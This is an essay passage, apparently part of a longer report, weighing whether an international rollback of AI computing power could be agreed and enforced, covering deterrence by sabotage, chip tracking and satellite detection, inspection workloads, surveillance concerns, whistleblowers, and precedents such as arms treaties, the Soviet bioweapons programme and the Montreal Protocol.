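Even if leaders wanted to keep an agreement, people at home might press them to break it. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is close to the $750 billion it would cost to buy back all the AI chips that existed in late 2025, along with their data centres. Every year of such spending adds to the number of people who would lose money from a rollback.

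Many of those people are ordinary shareholders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, more than any company before it. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days later, so having public shareholders did not prevent a short delay. Shareholders would have much more reason to oppose a permanent end to the company's main business.

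AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics. The campaign group Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with over $100 million. Brockman was one of its main backers, although he has since helped write OpenAI's call for limits. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Barnett expects most AI companies to fight restraint, because people who rise to lead them tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect to profit from it. He says they could also use their own AI to persuade the public.

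David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has a different suspicion about the companies' calls for regulation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. This may well be part of their motive for supporting mild rules, but it would be a poor reason to support a rollback, which would destroy their business as well.

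Voters are more cautious about AI than most companies are. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a poll that year for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent thought companies should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until scientists had shown it to be safe. Neither poll measured whether people would give up their own phones to prevent superhuman AI.

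Public support might also fade as people come to depend on AI. Barnett expects restraint to require more sacrifice as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, though lost jobs or a serious misuse of AI could turn people against it. His plan would let people keep the AI they already have. A rollback would take away both that AI and their phones, so any government that kept to it would probably face a rival party promising to bring them back.

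### Enforcement by threat

If countries can't trust one another to hold back, they might threaten one another instead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would treat as warning signs, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think some states would break even a signed treaty without the threat of force.

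Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the case, because data centres are easy to attack and very hard to defend. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

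The threats would escalate in steps. A country would begin by spying on a rival's AI company. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet computer virus did to Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that didn't work, it could openly use software to attack the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on illegal data centres relies on the more severe of these threats.

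In the first payoff table, a threat would work if it lowered the score for cheating from 72 to below 60. If a country whose project was sabotaged scored 50, its rivals would have to stop at least 55 per cent of such projects. Under a rollback, where cheating would score 90 and a failed attempt perhaps 40, they would have to stop at least 80 per cent. They would also have to find much smaller projects, since 1,000 chips would give the cheater a large lead.

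The main objection is that a threat like this could start a war. A government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project, or its rival could mistake sabotage for the start of a larger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this danger. They recommend agreeing in advance on what each step of the ladder means, letting inspectors in, and building data centres far from cities. They also say the standoff should not last for decades, though a rollback might have to last that long.

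A rollback would make escalation more dangerous, because it would remove some of the milder ways to respond to a violation. Countries with 1995 computers would find it hard to hack a modern data centre, especially one kept off any network. But they would still have aircraft and missiles, as they did in 1995, so they might have to choose between bombing the data centre and doing nothing.

Patell and Guest describe how fear of AI could lead to war even without MAIM. If other countries thought the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI and might use it to destroy them, they could attack first and accept the risk of nuclear escalation. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range, and are not sure themselves that AI could give any country such power.

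They suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by convincing other countries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. In the payoff tables, this would raise the score for being left behind. If that score rose from 20 to 35, a country that put the chance of extinction at 60 per cent would need only 7 per cent confidence in its rival to keep the agreement, down from 22 per cent.

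Such a promise is hard to believe, for reasons that also apply to a rollback. A penalty that seems severe now, such as damage to a country's reputation, may look trivial once the country has overwhelming power. By then, the people who made the promise may also have left office, or power may have changed what they want. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier when rivals are unsure how much power AI would give them, because they may then need only a little reassurance.

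### Is the chance to act disappearing?

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He describes fifteen ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Chips could spread to so many places that nobody could find them all. Researchers could discover how to train a dangerous model on many small groups of chips, or develop methods that need far fewer chips. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the highest rate, a gaming PC could do in about fifteen months what now takes 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit.

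The greatest difficulty would come after someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model. The model could run on a few chips, and its developers could not prove to other countries that they had deleted it, because companies make many copies of a model while training it. Governments would then have to monitor or remove every group of chips that could run it. For this reason, a rollback might look more attractive after a disaster than before.

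Barnett warns that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. He therefore wants governments to act now by tracking AI chips, keeping chip production in few countries and opening talks between the United States and China. These measures would cost much less than a rollback and make a later halt or rollback more practical.

One reply is that shared fear can change incentives quickly. Leaders who raised their estimate of the danger from 10 to 60 per cent would move from the first payoff table to the second without any change in technology. Barnett similarly argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to act against a country that did not.

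Some influential people did change their minds in 2026. Altman said that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position" for him. Wang helped write the 2025 paper that dismissed a moratorium, but in November 2026 he called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said that the whole industry probably had to change course. But both men still work for companies that are developing more powerful AI, and neither has asked his company to stop.

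Barnett's ratings partly support the reply. He considers four of his fifteen problems reversible, including the political influence of AI companies, countries' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible enforcement. Fear could change all of these. But it would not remove the five he rates as almost impossible to reverse, which include better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. A war between the United States and China could also make an agreement impossible even if both governments were terrified of AI, because they might want it more as a weapon.

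Fear of AI might not last as long as a rollback would have to. Over fifty years, the United States would have at least six presidents, and each could decide that the danger was exaggerated. If the rollback had worked, most voters by then would never have seen a modern AI and would know only from old accounts why their grandparents gave it up.

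## Could cheating be detected without mass surveillance?

Inspectors could probably find most large hidden data centres without watching the public, but they would have to search people's homes to find every computer faster than a 1995 desktop. Detection gets harder quickly as the illegal equipment gets smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into checking what declared chips are doing, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight sets of proposals for controlling AI and found that these deal mostly with declared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls, because smaller sites leave fewer signs.

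### Large data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find AI data centres using news reports, building permits and commercial satellite images. In the images they look for rows of cooling units, backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, which rarely occur together at a warehouse or factory. They measure the cooling fans to estimate how much power the site uses. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

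In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. The catalogue concentrates on the United States and on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden. Governments with their own satellites and spies could presumably find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size can fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but it usually needs cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. They base the 10-megawatt threshold on a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. They accept that one test isn't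 enough to establish the real limit. Satellite detection may also be less reliable than they think, because Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

Heat and electricity use can show that a building is full of running computers, but not what they are computing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a 700-megawatt site that was not used for AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, and many would look like AI data centres on an electricity meter. Someone would have to go inside to tell the difference. The draft treaty therefore includes challenge inspections, in which one country can ask for a visit to a suspicious building in another.

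These methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be hard to conceal.

### Chip factories and shipments

Inspectors could also track the chips. Scher (2025), the draft treaty's first author, guesses in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. If he is right, inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories. Barnett and colleagues think that tracking shipments through manufacturers is ready to use, but that inspections inside chip factories still need significant work.

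Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. They expect secret factories to become possible if dangerous AI comes to need only simpler chips. A world with 1995 computers would have this problem from the start. Its many 350-nanometre factories would be legal, and inspectors would have to check that none of them made more advanced chips.

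Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace most of the others too, which would leave roughly a million, or about 5 per cent of the total, with no known owner. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's lower figure of 1.5 per cent relies on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the chips outside the giant data centres.

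In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend relying more on tracking chips than on hunting for secret data centres. Better methods of distributed training may let many small sites work together, so no single building would need to be large enough to attract attention.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has tested part of this approach since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but lifted that restriction in July. It has since decided to allow sales of the H200, an improved version of the H100. Tang and Tran (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026) expect these sales to help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term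 without persuading China to stop developing its own chips.

Many restricted chips reached China anyway. C4ADS (2024), a research group that worked with the New York Times, searched over 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 Chinese buyers with links to the state. The table compares three estimates of the total number of chips that reached China.

| Source | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
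|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, used a statistical model to extrapolate from known cases. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

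Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also estimates the total from indictments and news investigations, which contain allegations about nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for this, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

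The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's middle guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect a quarter of it, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. For the same number of known cases, a 10 per cent detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. This is a poor record for export controls, which relied mostly on licences and on sellers checking their customers. But reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so smugglers only had to avoid being caught by the exporting side. Under a treaty that both countries had signed, Chinese police would be looking for undeclared chips too. The smuggling is therefore better evidence of what private smugglers can do than of how well a government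 could hide chips from a treaty partner.

A loss of 3 per cent would matter much more after a rollback, when as few as 1,000 hidden H100s would outperform the world's legal computers combined. Those 1,000 would be less than 0.01 per cent of the chips that existed in late 2025, so trackers would have to do hundreds of times better than export controls have.

### Chips that report on themselves

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check what the chips are doing. Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty would let them use cameras, site visits, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work in their own facility to see whether the results match. Barnett and colleagues rate regular visits and continuous monitoring of data centres as ready to use, but give automatic reporting by the chips their lowest rating.

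The proposed location checks rely on the speed of light. Servers in known places would send a message to a chip and time its reply. If the reply arrived within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so the check is reliable only if that key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart think protecting the key probably requires more secure chips than companies make now.

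Inspectors could also limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires sending little data. It could not efficiently join a larger training run, because chips in training constantly exchange corrections to the model. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, although better methods of distributed training might make it less effective.

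Compute accounting would compare the time that chips were available with the time that declared work needed. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 hours of chip time in a 30-day month. If the owner can account for 97 per cent of it, 21,600 hours are unexplained. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is enough for about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the amount for which the draft treaty would require permission. The accounts would therefore have to be very accurate, or the inspectors would need other evidence as well.

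*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six kinds of evidence, so that if one failed, the others could still catch a violation. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think a government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their plan also covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips for months at a time.

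Some of that work has begun, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a paper by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is fitting monitoring devices to a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing is testing similar equipment on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology, and a few racks can't show how it would perform across a country. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of sealed monitoring device that could be added to existing chips.

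Governments have not yet adopted a shared system for detecting cheating. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare one.

### Computers in homes

Nothing comparable exists for home computers, and Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype. A mobile network can identify the phones that connect to it, and software companies can recognise many computers that download updates. Neither can detect a computer that stays offline. Such a computer would also be hard to find from its electricity use, because even a gaming PC uses no more than a small heater.

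A limit of 16 H100 GPUs would mostly not affect people's homes. Scher hopes companies with that much hardware would declare it, since most obey the law and some employees would report companies that did not. He admits it is unclear whether inspectors could find the smaller sites.

A 1995 limit would cover nearly every modern phone and computer, as well as many televisions, cars and weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that regulating mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons would be very difficult politically. A 1995 limit would require inspectors to examine the electronics even in missiles and radar that contain no AI. Armed forces would have good reason to refuse, because the inspectors might learn how to defeat the weapons.

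### How many places would inspectors have to visit?

In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated how many data centres worldwide exceed various sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten use these estimates, which probably leave out some Chinese and private company sites. The next table compares the estimates with the number of homes in the world, roughly 2 billion. Those homes contain most of the world's more than 8 billion smartphones and Windows devices.

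Suppose inspectors visit every place four times a year. A team of four spends a week on each visit to a data centre and works fifty weeks a year. A home visit takes one inspector an hour, including travel, and each inspector works 1,700 hours a year. The last column is based on one false accusation per thousand visits.

| What the limit covers | Places to visit | Inspectors needed | False accusations each quarter |
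|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s | 335 to 1,325 | 110 to 420 | About 1 at most |
| Data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3,200 to 9,600 | 10 to 30 |
| Everything faster than a 1995 desktop | 2 billion homes | 4.7 million | 2 million |

The inspections in the first row are well within what governments already do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, monitors about 1,300 nuclear sites. The inspections in the second row would need a much larger agency, but its inspectors would still visit only businesses, universities and government buildings. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, so later visits could be short.

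The table counts only places that inspectors know about. A hidden site with 100 H100s would use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and the world has millions of such businesses. Inspectors could not visit them all, so they would need sales records and informants to choose which to check.

The third row requires over ten thousand times as many inspectors as the first, even though it leaves out offices, schools and vehicles. Phones are so small that four visits a year would achieve little unless inspectors could search cupboards and pockets. Governments could use fewer staff by searching only after a tip-off, but they would then depend on neighbours and relatives to inform on one another.

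### The charge of a police state

The blog post *AI doomers will doom us* argues that the limits Yudkowsky wants would require "an all-seeing police state". Inspectors would have to look inside every data centre. People can also train AI on ordinary processors, so the authorities would have to monitor all computation and forbid encryption. They would need observers in every chip factory and would have to watch electricity use in case someone had built a secret one. Such an authority could then declare other technologies dangerous and use the same powers against them.

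This argument holds even if everyone has good intentions. Supporters of a limit on compute expect to lower it as methods improve, and the draft treaty's limit could reach gaming PCs in under five years. By then the inspectors would have staff and legal powers, and they could truthfully say that the old limit no longer kept people safe. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that it could concentrate information and power. They would confine verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

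Krueger replies that once governments had removed AI chips and the factories that make them, they would have to watch only the people who know how to rebuild the industry. Chipmakers have well over 100,000 employees, though most could not rebuild a leading factory. Watching the rest would be a real intrusion, especially if it lasted for decades, but would affect a tiny part of the population.

Krueger's reply holds for a limit on AI chips as long as the remaining computers are too weak to train a dangerous model. It would fail for a return to 1995, because anyone who kept a smartphone would be breaking the law. Legal chip factories would also keep training new specialists, so the list of people to watch would grow.

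Scott Alexander replies by comparing Plan A with the rules for addictive medicines, which are ordinary business regulation. In Astral Codex Ten, he says that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced stricter chip rules than many people realise, as part of its plan to sell certain chips to China. According to him, chipmakers must identify their customers and certify that those customers keep the chips physically secure, and an outside laboratory must test the chips' performance. He points out that few people called this tyranny.

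Alexander also argues that people already accept more intrusive monitoring. Banks record what their customers buy, and staff at OpenAI have debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. These examples show that some critics are inconsistent, but existing surveillance is a poor reason to add more. His comparison with business regulation is better, because an inspector who counts chips in a Microsoft data centre learns nothing about private citizens, provided the monitoring equipment does not also record users' conversations.

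That reply works for large data centres and reasonably well for a limit at 16 H100s, since nearly all the owners are organisations. It becomes weaker as the limit approaches gaming PCs. Plan A would then rely on permits and redesigned chips, which would not require searching anyone's home. But games and AI use similar arithmetic, so a chip that blocked AI might also interfere with games. Some people would also object to a computer that could not run their own programs.

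The ban on cocaine, another of Alexander's examples, fits a 1995 limit much better than his comparison with medicines. He notes that the ban led to police raids without warning, street searches and violent cartels. Modern computers would be contraband like cocaine, except that billions of people already own one and many would want to keep it. The charge that enforcement would mean a police state is largely correct for a limit this low.

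A rollback would require less monitoring of how people use their computers than a narrower limit would. If every legal computer were too weak for dangerous AI, inspectors would not need to know what people did with their computers, and there would be no reason to forbid encryption. Old computers would also make some surveillance harder, such as recognising faces in millions of videos, but a police state does not need modern computers. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees for a population of 16 million, and kept most of their files on paper.

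### Secret research

Secret research is harder to detect than hardware because the researchers' office looks like any other in satellite images and their results can fit in a short document. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points in his plan.

Barnett and colleagues think governments could already keep track of where leading researchers live and work, but are less ready to monitor their computers and activities. In *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critic of AI regulation accepts that governments could limit hardware without seriously violating individual rights, because they can measure FLOP objectively and apply the same rule to everyone. The critic objects that limits on software or publication would require close surveillance of engineers.

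The narrower limits are more intrusive than they first appear. The draft treaty spares home computers partly by banning research, so governments would have to watch researchers more closely. Under a 1995 limit, a secret group could still work on theory but would have trouble testing its ideas, so governments could worry less about researchers' ideas but would have to worry more about whether they owned a modern computer.

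People involved in a secret project may be the best source of information about it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that AI companies' self-reports cannot replace outside checks, and recommends protecting employees who confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, neither of which requires new technology, to be effective because governments have used them before and they can reveal almost any kind of violation.

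Whistleblowers would be more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is over 99 per cent for 500 people and about 10 per cent for ten. In practice the chances would be lower, because the leaders would choose people they trusted and might threaten them. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme had a much larger staff, who kept it secret for years.

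Inspectors could interview employees separately and compare their answers. An employee who would never contact an inspector might still answer a direct question. Baker and colleagues are less confident in interviews than Scher and Thiergart are, because the success of an interview depends on how well people lie. They say better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them.

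Legal protection would also do little for an employee whose own government ran the project. That whistleblower would need a safe way to reach foreign inspectors, and perhaps a country willing to take in their whole family. Baker and colleagues list protecting whistleblowers from their own governments among the practical problems a treaty would have to solve.

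## Has any society given up a technology it already used?

Societies have given up technologies they already used, but usually only when people had a good substitute. No known society has chosen to give up anything as useful and widespread as modern computers. The closest precedent is the worldwide phase-out of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which didn't require people to give up their refrigerators.

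People who want to limit AI often cite earlier agreements. Scher's precedents for his AI treaty include the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. These cases differ in how much people had to give up. Some societies declined to develop a technology fully, others limited how many weapons they kept, and a few withdrew something already in wide use. Only the last of these resembles a return to 1995, which would demand more than a halt on new AI chips.

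### Technologies that nobody fully developed

In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning human babies, and no one is confirmed to have produced one. People have given up very little because of these bans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have been extremely dangerous for mothers and babies, and most infertile couples have other ways to have children. A country that allowed cloning would not gain an economic or military lead over its rivals.

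Gene splicing was more useful, and biologists gave up much less of it. In July 1974, a group of them published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023), no scientists had published such a letter before. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments needed stronger precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 but relaxed them within a few years, after the experiments proved safer than feared.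 By 1982, gene-spliced bacteria were making insulin for diabetics.

The general pause therefore lasted seven months. In a forum comment, Thorsteinson doubts that a voluntary pause would work for AI. In 1974, only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and none had products on sale that depended on continuing them.

### Nuclear weapons

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,200 at the start of 2026. Most of this cut of about 83 per cent took place in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The United States and Russia had far more warheads than they needed to deter each other, so they could dismantle most of them and still be able to destroy each other.

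The same percentage cut would affect computing much less. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so losing 83 per cent of it would undo only about nineteen months of growth at that rate. Reducing the computing power of late 2025's AI chips to that of all the personal computers of 1995 combined would require a cut of about 99.9998 per cent.

The nuclear limits have not lasted either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump wants China to join the next treaty, but China refuses. In November, the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty covering all the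 nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

The number of nuclear warheads available for use has risen from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

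A few countries have given up their nuclear weapons completely. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when the war on its borders was ending and its government wanted to escape international isolation. By 1996, Ukraine had sent Russia the roughly 1,900 long-range warheads the Soviet Union had left on its territory, although it had never fully controlled them. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, so a government asked to hand over its best computers would probably be wary of similar promises.

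The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a lesson researchers have drawn for AI, which is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it preserves one country's lead. A halt on new AI chips would preserve the American lead, because most existing chips are in the United States. A rollback would bring every country to the same level, which might make it look fairer to China.

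### The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972, it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also produced vaccines and medicines.

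In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists could not investigate properly until the early 1990s, when they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then, a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the convention.

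Former members of the programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. In a stag hunt, cooperation fails because of this kind of mistrust.

Inspectors could recognize a violation of a 1995 limit more easily than they could have recognized a Soviet biological weapons program, because a fast chip would be illegal whatever its owner did with it. The tanks used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, so finding a tank proves little. But 1,000 H100s would be much easier to hide than a network of laboratories and factories.

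Countries have complied better with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and does provide for inspections. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Armies had used such weapons widely in the First World War, so members were giving up a technology that had already been used in war. However, gas is not very effective against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and armies have other weapons that usually work better. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its stock and continued to use chemical weapons.

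### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used to be common in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

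Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments at first agreed only to halve CFC production over about a decade. They later tightened this to a nearly complete ban, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing ones. Every country eventually joined. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances have gone out of use.

Substitutes made the CFC phase-out possible. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs and then with HFCs, which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. Governments later restricted those chemicals too. Electronics companies, which had cleaned circuit boards with one of the CFCs, switched to water or found ways to avoid cleaning the boards. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed strict limits until the late 1980s, and the prospect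 of selling substitutes probably helped change its position. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change, and treaty members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

The Montreal Protocol restricted the production of CFCs but let people keep products that contained them, so a family could use its old refrigerator until it broke. In that respect, even the best example of giving up a technology is more like halting the production of AI chips than collecting the world's computers.

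The protocol also exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators expected little to leak and thought such use would decline. A study described in Down To Earth found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Exemptions for car electronics, hospital scanners or weapons could weaken a computing rollback in the same way.

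In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had officially almost stopped making it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions soon returned to about their earlier level.

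The cheating lasted several years, but outsiders could detect it without entering a factory because CFCs spread through the atmosphere. Chips leave no such trace, and a few years of hidden work on superintelligence could be fatal, while a few years of illegal foam production did limited harm. Ozone monitoring also has to be maintained. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

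The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering. Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic hole the largest in a decade, but a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) says it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* objects to attempts to stop AI because nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. The same was true of CFCs, which any competent chemist could still make. The Montreal Protocol worked because governments controlled the factories, and a halt on chip production would require the same control.

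The researcher Zahar Koretsky lists the pesticide DDT, coal and weather modification in war among the technologies people have successfully abandoned (Maastricht University, 2019). Coal does not belong on the list, because the world burned record amounts of it in the 2020s. Farmers could replace DDT with other pesticides, and armies had not relied heavily on changing the weather.

### Did Japan give up guns?

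The most famous example of a society giving up a technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, soldiers with guns helped defeat one of the country's most feared armies.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then returned to the sword by choice. From 1607, according to Perrin, the government made gunsmiths get permission for each order and gradually approved fewer. He thought the samurai, Japan's warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer with little training kill an expert swordsman. Japan was also hard to invade, so it could neglect guns without much risk. Guns became important again only after American warships arrived in 1853. Perrin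 saw this as evidence that people can reject a weapon they already have, and hoped it might encourage nuclear disarmament.

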